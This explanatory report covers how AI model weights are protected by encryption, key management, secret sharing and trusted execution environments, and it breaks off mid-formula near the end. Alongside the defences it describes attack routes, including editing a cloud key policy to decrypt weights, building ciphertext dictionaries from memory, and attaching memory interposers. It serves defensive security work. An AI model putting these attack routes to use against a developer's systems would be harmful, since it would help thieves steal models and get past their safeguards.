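# Protecting AI model weights with trusted execution environments and hardware encryption, and protecting the keys that unlock them

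## What has to be protected, and from whom

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Developers of the most capable models keep their weights secret, partly to protect an expensive product and partly because some models could help criminals or hostile states do serious harm. Encryption scrambles the file so that only the holder of a key can read it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the weights while the model is running, by isolating part of the chip's operation so that the machine's own operating system and administrators cannot read or alter it. Both technologies depend on secret keys, so attackers might target either the ciphers or the keys.

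### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives the economic case for guarding the weights above everything else. Training a model takes data, research and computing power, and the weights hold the result. RAND, a policy research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but needs enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the layout of its mathematical operations, which the structure of the weights may reveal. These prices date from 2024, but the argument depends only on the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it.

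A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Companies that keep their weights closed can put safeguards between the user and the model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls such safeguards "effectively meaningless" once people can run the model themselves. He is discussing models with published weights, but the same holds for a stolen copy.

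### Why a running model needs its weights in the clear

Running a trained model, which is called inference, means multiplying numbers that represent the text so far by large tables of weights, layer after layer, for every token of the answer. Encrypted weights look like random numbers, and multiplying by them produces nonsense. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the Claude developer Anthropic, therefore treats full decryption as a requirement of inference. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on encrypted data, would remove this requirement, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that inference demands.

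Security engineers usually divide data into three states, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* does. Weights are data at rest when stored on a disk, data in transit when crossing a network, and data in use when in the memory of a machine that is computing with them. Ordinary encryption protects stored and transmitted weights well, but it doesn't protect weights in use. Unless something else protects the memory, whoever controls the machine can read the weights from it.

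### Keys, signatures and hashes

A symmetric key is a secret number that both encrypts and decrypts. A 32-byte key has 2^256 possible values, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, so nobody can find it by trying them all. Symmetric encryption is fast, so it is the normal choice for large files. The key that encrypts the weights is called the data key.

A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Only the private key can decrypt data encrypted with the public key. This lets a stranger send the owner a secret, such as a symmetric key, without the two having shared a secret before.

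Key pairs can also be used to sign messages. The owner computes a signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with that private key and that the message has not changed since. Someone who steals the private key can sign anything in the owner's name, and the signature will still pass the check.

A hash is a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes, that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash completely, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A signer can therefore identify an exact program by signing its hash.

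### A model of one terabyte

For example, a model with 1 trillion parameters (here, another word for weights), stored at one byte each, takes up a file of 1 terabyte (TB), or 10^12 bytes. This size is realistic, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of mid-2025 at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. In this example, one machine serves the model using eight GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, and each GPU holds 125 gigabytes of it. The file is encrypted on disk with a 32-byte data key.

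Copying the file's 8 × 10^12 bits over a 1 gigabit per second (10^9 bits per second) connection takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The 256-bit key fits in a single network packet and takes about a quarter of a microsecond to send.

Developers use the weight file's large size to help protect it. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 lists ten notable controls on the company's weights, starting with limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments. These limits make the theft of a multi-terabyte file slower and easier to notice. At 1 megabit per second, copying 1 TB takes about 93 days. Copying the key at the same rate takes about a quarter of a millisecond, and no limit that leaves the network usable would prevent its theft.

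A stolen key, however, is useless without the ciphertext, the encrypted file, which is as large as the original and just as slow to copy. If every copy of the ciphertext stays inside the developer's own network, the traffic limit still slows the theft after the key has been lost. But often the ciphertext will have left already. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list deployment with cloud providers, on servers close to users and on customers' own premises as reasons to encrypt a model in this way, and in all of these the file is on somebody else's disks. An attacker could also copy it slowly, over months, and wait for an opportunity to get the key. The more freely a developer distributes the ciphertext because it is encrypted, the more the model's security depends on the 32-byte key.

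### What a trusted execution environment adds

Protecting the key is not enough, because the eight-GPU machine has to decrypt the file to use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic define a TEE by three properties: isolation, no debugging access, and attestation.

Isolation means that the hardware prevents everything else on the machine from accessing the TEE's memory, including the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can ordinarily read all memory. RAND's guide describes the usual mechanism, an encryption engine that encrypts data before they go into memory and decrypts them only when the computation needs them. The absence of debugging access means that breakpoints, traces and performance counters, which engineers normally use to observe a program from outside, do not work inside the TEE. Attestation means that the TEE can produce a signed statement of which software it has loaded.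 The statement contains a hash of that software, called a measurement.

In the example, each property blocks one way an administrator of the host machine could get at the weights. Without isolation, the administrator could copy the decrypted terabyte out of memory. With a debugger, the administrator could stop the inference software while it handles the data key. Without attestation, the administrator could secretly substitute a version of the software that writes the decrypted weights to disk. Attestation lets the model's owner compare the software's measurement with the expected one and withhold the data key if they differ. Hardware has to enforce these properties because privileged software can switch off protections that are implemented only in other privileged software.

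A TEE leaves the model's owner dependent on somebody else's private key, which signs the TEE's attestations. An attestation can be trusted only if that key is safe, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic include the key's safety among the things the service provider must guarantee.

### The attackers

How much these properties help depends on who is attacking. An outside intruder starts with no access and gets in over the network, through a software flaw or a stolen password. A TEE still protects the weights if the intruder takes over the host's operating system, but not if the intruder takes over the inference software inside the TEE or the account that controls which machines receive the data key.

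A cloud administrator has legitimate control of the host, and TEEs exist largely for this case. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a provider's staff may also have administration interfaces that let them duplicate or reconfigure a service and change its security policies. A rule about who gets the key protects little if the same administrator can change it.

An insider at the developer may be authorized to use the weights or the key. Isolating the weights from the host does not stop someone who can get a decrypted copy on request. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may want to deny itself direct access to the weights from the start of training.

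A state intelligence service may gain physical access. It can open the machine, attach equipment to the memory or recruit somebody in the datacenter. RAND's list of threats extends to armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND adds that developers have a much harder task in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

RAND lists 38 ways of getting at model weights, in nine categories. It also sorts attackers into five grades of capability, each including the abilities of the grades below. Each grade has a corresponding security level, which is the protection a developer needs to withstand attackers of that grade.

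| Level | Attacker that the protection should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs with small budgets |
| SL2 | Professional attackers who take opportunities as they find them |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime and insiders |
| SL4 | State-sponsored groups and other leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | The most capable states, with an operation tailored to the target |

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, asked them how feasible each attack was for each grade of attacker, and assigned countermeasures to the lowest level at which the attack became a realistic threat. In its announcement of the study, RAND (2024) gave an amateur less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and the most capable state more than 80 percent. Those figures assume an average technology company with commonplace defences, not a leading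 AI developer. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so the evidence for SL4 and SL5 is the least settled. RAND thought it prudent to assume that its estimates of the threat were too low.

### What RAND asks of a TEE at SL4 and SL5

At the two highest levels, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, which means computation inside an attested TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise the three assurances RAND wants from it.

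The TEE must protect against physical attack as well as an administrator prying through software, because an SL5 attacker may have the machine on a lab bench.

The key that encrypts the weights must be generated confidentially inside the TEE and stay there. This is stricter than another common arrangement, in which an outside service holds the key and sends it to any TEE that passes attestation. The outside service gives attackers another place to steal the key from.

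The code inside the TEE must be specified in advance, audited and signed. The audit must establish that the code does not leak the weights and accesses them only as the workload requires. Attestation cannot replace the audit, because it can only show that the expected program is running. If that program has a flaw that leaks the weights, the attestation will still be valid.

In 2024 RAND listed confidential computing among several measures that were feasible within a year but not yet widely implemented. It was still listed as a need two years later, when *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank the field's needs. They ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular (formerly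 Pattern Labs) and disclose that the company could profit from the recommendations, although the ones they single out concern testing, auditing and standards more than TEEs.

### Where developers stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3. It attributed this to two unnamed people, according to a Reuters account carried by Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the claim, and neither company responded immediately. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* gives the on-the-record view of Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

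The evidence for Anthropic is better because the company has published its own account. Its Risk Report of February 2026 describes protection against most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. It excludes state attackers with capabilities such as novel chains of unknown software flaws. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The position had not changed by August, when, according to the rud.is security blog's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's next report conceded that no frontier developer, Anthropic included, could meet the higher standard of protecting against these groups. Anthropic calls its own standard ASL-3, which belongs to a different scale from RAND's SL3. RAND's SL3 is meant to cover insiders, and Anthropic excludes the best-placed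 ones, so the company's description roughly fits the placement "at or just below SL3". OpenAI's placement rests on Rosen and the two unnamed sources, with no comparable document to support it.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks SL3 down into 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack and estimates that a developer can put them in place within six to 12 months. The higher levels are harder to reach. Rosen told the Financial Times that withstanding a capable state would mean isolating systems from external networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow a developer's work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* illustrates the difficulty. In May 2026 the company was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes and planned to run inference in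 isolated environments "in the near future", but it had given little attention to matching physical controls and only then added datacenter physical security to its goals.

Few thefts of weights are publicly known. In 2024 RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Other thefts may have stayed secret. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state operations they knew of had never become public.

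## Encrypting stored weights and deciding who holds the key

The data key that encrypts the one-terabyte weight file in the example also needs protection. The standard method is envelope encryption, in which a second key, the wrapping key, encrypts the data key. The wrapping key stays in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request and never releases them in readable form.

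### Envelope encryption, step by step

The process starts on the machine that holds the finished weights. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* recommends generating the data key there and using it with AES-256 in Galois/Counter Mode (GCM). AES is the most widely used symmetric cipher, and GCM is a way of applying it to long data and detecting tampering. Sending the weights to the HSM for encryption isn't practical, because Google's key service accepts at most 64 kibibytes per request and the terabyte would take about 15 million requests.

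The program then cuts the file into chunks, partly because GCM can encrypt no more than about 69 gigabytes in one operation. At 50 megabytes each, there are 20,000 chunks, or 2,500 for each of the eight GPUs, and the machine can decrypt many at once. Each chunk gets a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. A repeated nonce would reveal the difference between two chunks and could let an attacker forge others.

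The program produces a 16-byte authentication tag with each encrypted chunk. According to Amazon Web Services, the tag covers the ciphertext and any additional data the user wants to authenticate but not encrypt. For a weight file, the additional data should include the chunk's position, the total number of chunks and the model version. Otherwise, someone with write access to the disk could swap two chunks or drop the last few, and every remaining chunk would still pass its own check. The nonces and tags add only 560 kilobytes to a terabyte of weights.

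Next, the program sends the 32-byte data key to the HSM, which encrypts it under the wrapping key and returns the wrapped key. The program erases the plain data key from memory and stores the wrapped key beside the ciphertext, which is safe because the wrapped key is encrypted. An owner can add layers by encrypting the wrapping key under another key. But as AWS notes, the top key, called the root key, has to remain in plaintext somewhere, and HSMs are designed to protect that key.

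To load the model, a machine fetches the ciphertext and the wrapped key, then sends the wrapped key to the HSM to unwrap. The HSM's owner may require the machine to pass attestation first. Once the key is unwrapped, the machine decrypts the chunks and rejects any whose tag does not match.

### What each stolen item is worth

| Stolen item | Value alone | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
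| Ciphertext | None | The data key, or the wrapped key and a way to unwrap it |
| Wrapped data key | None | The ciphertext and a way to unwrap the key |
| Plain data key | None | The ciphertext |
| Wrapping key | None | The ciphertext and wrapped key of any model it protects |
| Permission to have the HSM unwrap keys | None | The same as for the wrapping key, before the owner withdraws the permission |
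| Decrypted weights | The whole model | Computing power |

The ciphertext and the wrapped key are usually stored together, so a thief who copies the storage gets both. The thief then needs the wrapping key, but doesn't have to extract it from the HSM if they can use a stolen account to make the HSM unwrap the data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this as changing the condition for decrypting a model from knowing the key to being authorized by the key service's policy. This is an improvement because an owner can log the use of a permission and withdraw it, but anyone who can edit the policy can get the weights.

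### Leaving the wrapping key with the cloud provider

The most convenient choice is the cloud provider's own key service. AWS says in *Key stores* that it designed its service so that nobody, including its employees, can retrieve a customer's keys in plaintext or use them without permission. It promises 99.999 percent availability, which allows about five minutes of outage a year, and keeps several encrypted copies of each key. The customer sets the policy on who may use the key and can schedule its deletion.

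Pattern Labs and Anthropic illustrate the weakness with an attack on an AWS customer. The attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account, finds the ciphertext in a storage bucket and looks up which key protects it. The attacker then makes a small edit to that key's policy to gain permission to decrypt, and the HSM performs the decryption as designed.

A customer can also generate a key elsewhere and import it, which lets them keep a backup outside AWS and delete AWS's copy at any time. The customer has to make sure the backup survives. While the imported key is in AWS, it is as vulnerable to the policy edit as a key generated there.

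### Holding the key oneself

Customers who want more control can rent dedicated HSMs or keep the key outside the cloud. AWS's *External key stores* describes the second option, in which AWS encrypts the data key with its own key and sends the result to proxy software run by the customer. The proxy passes it to the customer's key manager for a second encryption, so neither AWS nor the customer can decrypt it alone. The cloud company CoreWeave announced in October 2026 that its customers could encrypt stored data with keys from their own key manager, their own HSM or another cloud's key service. This covers only data at rest, and CoreWeave said it still intended to add protection for data in use across CPUs and GPUs.

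The customer now carries the risk of outages. If the external key manager fails, nobody can unwrap a data key until it recovers, and if the customer permanently loses the external key, the data are unrecoverable. AWS offers no availability guarantee for external or customer-owned HSMs and recommends them only for workloads with few requests per second. Loading weights is such a workload, since a machine may need to unwrap a key only once each time it starts. Machines already running keep the weights in memory and can continue through an outage, but a machine that restarts during one can't decrypt the weights until the key manager recovers.

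AWS calls all these options equally secure and advises against external key stores. It has an interest in customers trusting its own HSMs, but the claim is reasonable if "secure" refers to how well the hardware guards the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic are concerned with an attacker who controls the owner's cloud account. They argue that running the key service on the owner's own machine removes the danger of the policy edit. But the owner then has to secure a connection over an outside network and build a service that protects its keys and checks attestations correctly, which they consider difficult.

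An external key store gives this benefit only if the owner sets up the proxy to apply the owner's rules to every request. A proxy that approves everything AWS forwards will also approve requests from an intruder who has edited the AWS policy.

RAND's requirements favour dedicated hardware above the lowest security levels. At SL2, RAND asks for 256-bit encryption with keys held in a key management system, and an ordinary cloud service meets this requirement. At SL3, devices that store encryption keys must not be shared with other organisations. Read literally, this rule excludes AWS's standard HSMs, which serve many customers.

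### A key that even the owner never sees

RAND's rule for SL4 is that the key must originate in the TEE and stay there. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the owner has to run the key service inside the same TEE as the model to meet this rule. Only the approved software in the TEE can then decrypt the weights, and no administrator at the cloud provider or the developer can read the key or give it to another program.

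Such a key is hard to preserve because some TEEs based on virtual machines have no storage that survives a restart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest leaving the TEE running permanently and storing the key in its encrypted memory, which they admit complicates the engineering. A power failure would then destroy the key and make the ciphertext useless. To guard against this, the TEE could share the key with TEEs on other machines after checking their attestations, although this loosens RAND's rule that the key stay within the TEE. Otherwise, the owner needs another copy of the weights, encrypted under a different key.

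RAND goes further at SL5 and rules out any way of retrieving a lost key, because attackers could use the same route. Experts told RAND that even in well-defended organisations, some people in operations or legal departments may have emergency access to all the relevant encryption keys. Such access bypasses many of the other defences. Without a recovery route, a developer who loses every key has to train the model again.

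The weights also have to get into the TEE. If training takes place outside it, a plaintext copy exists before the encrypted one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either hardening the training machines and destroying the plaintext as soon as the encrypted copy is ready, or training inside a TEE from the start.

### Rotation, backups and checkpoints

Replacing the wrapping key, called rotation, takes little computation with envelope encryption. The HSM unwraps each data key and wraps it again under the new key, leaving the encrypted weights unchanged. For 100 files of a terabyte each, this means re-encrypting 3,200 bytes of keys instead of 100 terabytes of weights. Google Cloud recommends rotating wrapping keys regularly and after any suspected incident.

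Rotating the wrapping key takes little work but gives limited protection. It stops a thief who has the old wrapping key but has not yet copied the old wrapped data keys, provided that none of those remain in a backup. It doesn't stop an intruder whose stolen account still has permission to unwrap keys, because the HSM will use the new wrapping key for that account too. If the data key itself has leaked, the owner must encrypt the whole file again under a new one. At 2 gigabytes per second this takes just over eight minutes, but the old data key still opens any ciphertext that a thief copied before then.

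A backup of the encrypted weights can't be decrypted if the owner has lost the means to unwrap the data key. AWS's database encryption software can wrap one data key under several wrapping keys, and the same method works for weights. The owner might keep one wrapping key in the HSM for daily use and a recovery key in another HSM at a different site. Either key can then unwrap the data key, so a thief would need only one of them, and the recovery key needs protection at least as strong as the everyday one.

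Training produces many more files to protect. Developers save the weights at intervals so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash, and the last of these checkpoints may be almost as capable as the finished model. Google Cloud's advice to generate a new data key at every write suits checkpoints well, because each one gets its own key. The owner can then make a checkpoint permanently unreadable, even if the ciphertext survives on a forgotten backup, by destroying any unwrapped copies of its data key and either the wrapped copies or the wrapping key that opens them. If one wrapping key covers every checkpoint and the released model, the owner can't destroy it without losing them all.

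Encrypting the stored weights and guarding the key does not protect plaintext copies. Researchers may copy weights to another server for an experiment, or an automatic backup may pick them up before encryption. RAND therefore asks developers at SL2 either to prevent untracked copies or to search the network for them regularly. At SL3, it asks them to keep the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, let at most 20 people make full copies, and require approval for each copy from several people, including a senior executive. Compressed versions also count as copies, since RAND notes that models perform decently with only 4 bits per weight. A 500-gigabyte file could therefore hold a usable copy of the example model.

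### Splitting the root key

Whoever holds the recovery copy of a root key can misuse it or lose it. Giving copies to five people makes loss unlikely, but any one of them can then misuse the key. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a key into n shares so that any k of them are enough to reconstruct it, but k − 1 reveal nothing about it.

The method works because k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1, just as two points determine a straight line. For k = 3, the owner chooses a quadratic, f(x) = s + ax + bx², where s is the secret and a and b are random. The shares are f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. For a 256-bit key, p must be larger than 2^256.

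For example, let p = 17, the secret be 7 and the polynomial be 7 + 3x + 5x². The five shares, f(1) to f(5) modulo 17, are 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11. For any quadratic, f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3), so the first three custodians can recover the secret by computing 45 − 48 + 10 = 7. (Other groups of three use different multipliers.) If only the first two meet, they know that the secret is f(3) − 3 modulo 17, but f(3) could be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret could be too, however much computing power they have.

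Now suppose that each of five custodians has a 5 percent chance of being compromised during the life of the key, and is unreachable 10 percent of the time. The probabilities depend on how many shares the owner requires:

| Shares required | Chance that a thief gets enough | Chance that the owner can't assemble enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
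| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The 23 percent figure is 1 − 0.95⁵. For three of five, the chance of theft is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four or five custodians are compromised, which is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵. Replacing 0.05 with 0.10 and 0.95 with 0.90 gives the chance that the key can't be recovered.

If decryption requires every share, losing one share makes the data unrecoverable. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul its own election, which used a related scheme with three trustees. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the association's explanation that one trustee had "irretrievably lost their private key", so nobody could decrypt the result. The association decided to rerun the election and require only two of the three shares,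 which gave up the original protection against two trustees colluding.

The percentages in the table assume that custodians fail independently, but they often won't. Five employees of one company may use the same model of laptop, fall for the same fraudulent message or take orders from the same executive. If there is even a 1 percent chance of a single event that exposes all five shares, the risk of theft under the three-of-five rule rises from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent. Requiring a fourth share would then reduce the risk by almost nothing, while using custodians in different organisations, with different equipment, could reduce it a good deal. Absences also coincide, for instance over a holiday. Unlike an absent custodian, a lost share does not come back, so the owner should issue a new set before more are lost.

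Secret sharing also leaves the key vulnerable when the custodians combine their shares, because the whole key then exists on one machine and malware there can steal it in a single session. The custodians should therefore enter their shares directly into an HSM or a TEE.

### Checking that the custody is real

An owner can have all these arrangements on paper and still have a plaintext copy on a research server or a recovery key that doesn't work. To find stray copies, the owner should first list every file from which someone could rebuild the model, including checkpoints, compressed versions and backups. This inventory should also record the data key that protects each file and the wrapping keys that decrypt that data key. The owner should then search the actual disks and check that the results match the inventory. Any file found only in the search is a copy outside the controls.

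A trial recovery tests the backups. Three of the five custodians, including the two who did not take part in the previous trial, should load their shares into a spare HSM, unwrap a data key and decrypt some of the file. Decrypting one chunk with a valid tag proves the key is right, but only a full decryption proves the other 19,999 chunks are intact. Where the policy forbids recovery, as at SL5, the owner should instead test that an emergency request fails.

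Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service to decrypt weights. For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the service offline until a machine needs it. Since unwrapping is rare, the owner can match each log entry to a planned machine start. If 40 machines started but the log shows 41 unwrappings, the extra one needs an explanation. RAND wants these logs to be impossible to edit, with hardware enforcing this at SL4, because an intruder with an administrator's account could otherwise delete the entry. The log records only requests to the HSM, so a thief who copies the data key from a machine that has already unwrapped it can decrypt the weights elsewhere without adding an entry.

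## Keeping the processor's memory unreadable to the machine's operator

Once a machine has unwrapped the data key, the key and the decrypted weights are in its memory. On a rented server, the cloud provider's hypervisor, which creates virtual machines and divides the hardware among them, can ordinarily read all that memory. A processor TEE blocks this access by encrypting whatever leaves the chip and checking which virtual machine owns each piece of memory.

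### From the disk to the processor

Suppose the example machine uses AMD's SEV-SNP, which puts a whole virtual machine inside the TEE. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, who work for Confidential.ai, a company that builds on SEV-SNP, describe the hardware in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). Before the virtual machine starts, the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, generates a random AES key for it. The Secure Processor loads this memory key straight into the memory controller, the circuit through which the chip reads and writes memory. The hypervisor can't read the key, and every virtual machine gets a different one.

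Intel's chips work similarly. According to Intel (2026), the processor derives a machine-wide key at boot from a secret fused into the chip and a value that can change at every restart. For TDX, Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP, the processor also generates a new key for each confidential virtual machine, as *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) explains.

On the AMD machine, a 50-megabyte chunk of encrypted weights takes the following path:

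1. The disk writes the chunk into shared memory, which the hypervisor can also read. This reveals nothing, because the data key still protects the chunk.
2. The virtual machine copies the chunk into its private memory.
3. The processor decrypts the chunk with the data key and checks its tag. The plaintext weights are now in the processor's caches, the small, fast memories on the chip.
4. As the caches fill up, the chip moves the weights out to the memory modules. The memory controller encrypts them on the way with the memory key.
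5. When the program needs the weights again, the memory controller decrypts them on the way in.

The plaintext exists only inside the processor until the virtual machine sends the weights to the GPUs. Someone who pulls out the memory modules gets ciphertext, and the key disappears when the machine loses power.

### Checking who owns each page

Encryption stops the hypervisor from reading the weights, but it still controls where data sits in memory, because it keeps the table that translates the virtual machine's addresses into physical ones. The hypervisor could save an old encrypted page and put it back later. The page would decrypt correctly, and the virtual machine would act on outdated data, such as a list of approved users from before the owner removed one. AMD's earlier designs, SEV and SEV-ES, had no defence against this.

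SEV-SNP adds a reverse map table, with a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory, or about 3.9 gigabytes per terabyte. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page, the page's address within that machine, and whether the machine has accepted it. The processor checks the entry whenever the virtual machine uses private memory.

Suppose page X holds the data at address A, and the hypervisor wants to substitute page Y. It must first assign Y to address A in the table, and the instruction that does this always marks the page as not accepted. When the virtual machine next reads address A, the processor finds that the owner and address match but the page has not been accepted, so it raises an exception. The virtual machine had already accepted a page at A, so only a substitution can explain the exception, and it should shut down. The protection depends partly on the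 virtual machine's kernel, because if the kernel accepts Y instead, the hypervisor can switch between X and Y from then on without detection.

The processor also blocks the hypervisor from writing to private pages, and the same table stops devices from reading or writing them. The hypervisor can still read these pages, since it gets only ciphertext.

TDX relies on the TDX Module to protect the virtual machine. This Intel software runs in a processor mode closed to the hypervisor. Each 64-byte line of memory also carries an ownership bit. If the hypervisor reads a private line, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. The hypervisor can still overwrite the line, but the virtual machine's next read of it then fails.

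### What the owner still has to trust

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that could break the protection if faulty or malicious. TEEs shrink it by excluding the host's operating system and, in most designs, the hypervisor. The four main designs differ in which components remain.

| Design | What it isolates | Software the owner must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program, called an enclave | The enclave's code and Intel's microcode and attestation software |
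| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Everything in the virtual machine, the TDX Module and its loaders, and Intel's microcode and attestation software |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Everything in the virtual machine, and AMD's microcode and Secure Processor firmware |
| AWS Nitro | A virtual machine, or an enclave split off from one | Everything in the isolated machine, and AWS's hypervisor and controller firmware |

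(Microcode is the updatable low-level code inside a processor.)

SGX can have the smallest trusted computing base, because an enclave doesn't need to contain an operating system. But inference software normally expects an operating system, GPU drivers and many libraries. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) notes that a confidential virtual machine can run an unmodified operating system. However, a flaw in any privileged part of that software may expose the weights.

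An owner who chooses TDX also depends on SGX. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe how the TDX Module passes its report to a special SGX enclave, which turns it into a signed attestation. A weakness in SGX can therefore undermine a TDX machine's attestations, even if the machine's owner has never written an enclave.

Chipmakers' own software can fail too. SEV-SNP uses entries in the reverse map table to protect the rest of it, so the table can't protect itself during setup. AMD gave that step to the Secure Processor, but *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) found a flaw in the setup that broke SEV-SNP's guarantees.

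Nitro moves storage, networking and management onto separate controllers built by AWS, and its hypervisor remains in the trusted computing base. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, AWS designed the system to prevent operator access entirely, includes this guarantee in its service terms and had a third party verify it. They add that such controls are hard for outsiders to check. Nitro suits model owners who worry about intruders or their own administrators. Because AWS both designs the isolation and operates the machines, protection against AWS itself depends on a contract and an audit.

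Intel's and AMD's designs don't completely remove the cloud provider from the trusted computing base. Asad and colleagues note that the company running the hypervisor usually also houses the hardware. Even if the owner of the weights doesn't trust that company to run the hypervisor, they must trust it to house the hardware, because equipment attached to a running machine can defeat the protection.

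### Why repeated values are visible

AMD and Intel both encrypt memory with AES in a mode called XTS or its close relative XEX. The controller encrypts 16 bytes at a time. For each 16-byte block it computes a tweak, T, by encrypting the block's address. If P is the plaintext, K the memory key and ⊕ the XOR operation (which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ), the ciphertext is

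C = AES_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

A 64-byte line of memory contains four such blocks, each with its own tweak. Because T depends on the address, the same weights stored at two addresses produce unrelated ciphertexts. If an attacker copies a ciphertext to another address, the controller decrypts it with the wrong tweak and produces nonsense.

The XTS formula has no input that changes over time, so two ciphertexts at the same address under the same key are equal exactly when their plaintexts are equal. The GCM mode used for the weight file avoids such repeats with a fresh nonce, but doing this in memory would mean storing a new nonce for every line at every write, whereas XTS needs no extra space.

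For example, imagine a program that signs messages with a 256-bit private key. It works through the key one bit at a time, and writes the current bit into the same 16-byte block, leaving the other bytes of the block unchanged. An observer who can see the ciphertext, and for whom every write reaches memory, records the first byte each time:

| Write | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
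| Ciphertext begins | 9c | 9c | 41 | 9c | 41 | 41 |

The bits must be either 001011 or 110100, so six writes have reduced 64 possibilities to two. After 256 writes, the observer has two candidates for the whole key and can test both against the public key, without having broken AES or learned the memory key.

An observer can also build a dictionary by recording the ciphertext of each known value the program writes to the address, and use it to recognise those values later. A block with only 256 possible values needs at most 256 entries.

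Model weights are a poor target for either method. A block of the example model holds sixteen one-byte weights, which have an enormous number of possible combinations. The weights also don't change after loading, so the observer sees only one ciphertext per block and has nothing to compare it with. Cryptographic keys are more exposed because programs process them repeatedly and in small pieces. A thief who can't read the weights from memory may still work out a key that unlocks them.

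Only AMD's newer chips offer ciphertext hiding, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from seeing the ciphertext of private pages. TDX's fixed pattern has the same purpose. Neither helps against an interposer, a circuit board placed between the processor and its memory to read the ciphertext directly from the wires. Intel acknowledges that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue used one to build a ciphertext dictionary.

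Programmers can reduce the leak by mixing a new random value into sensitive data at every write, which takes extra storage. Intel warns that adding randomness only once just makes the dictionary larger.

### Integrity tags and freshness

XTS doesn't detect tampering. If someone alters a block of ciphertext, the controller decrypts it to 16 meaningless bytes and passes them on. Some Intel processors can therefore store a 28-bit tag with each 64-byte line. The controller computes the tag from the ciphertext, the tweak, the ownership bit and a secret key, and checks it on every read. A random alteration has about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing. Intel keeps the tags in space otherwise used for correcting memory errors, which avoids additional reads but leaves less room for error correction.

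TDX can also run without the tags, using only the ownership bit. This stops attacks by software on the host, but *Intel TDX Demystified* notes that an attacker with direct access to the memory can set both the contents of a line and its ownership bit.

A tag shows that the controller once wrote this data at this address, but not that the data is fresh, meaning the latest version. An attacker who records a line with its tag can put both back later, and the check will succeed. Restoring an old copy of the weights would usually achieve nothing, because the weights don't change. But the inference software's other data does change, including its instructions about who may use the model and where the output may go, so restoring an old copy of that data could help an attacker.

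The first version of SGX provided freshness by giving each line a version number, v, that increased at every write. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) gives the formulas, in which a is the address and ‖ means joining two numbers together:

C = P ⊕ AES_K(a ‖ v)

tag = Hash(C ‖ a ‖ v)

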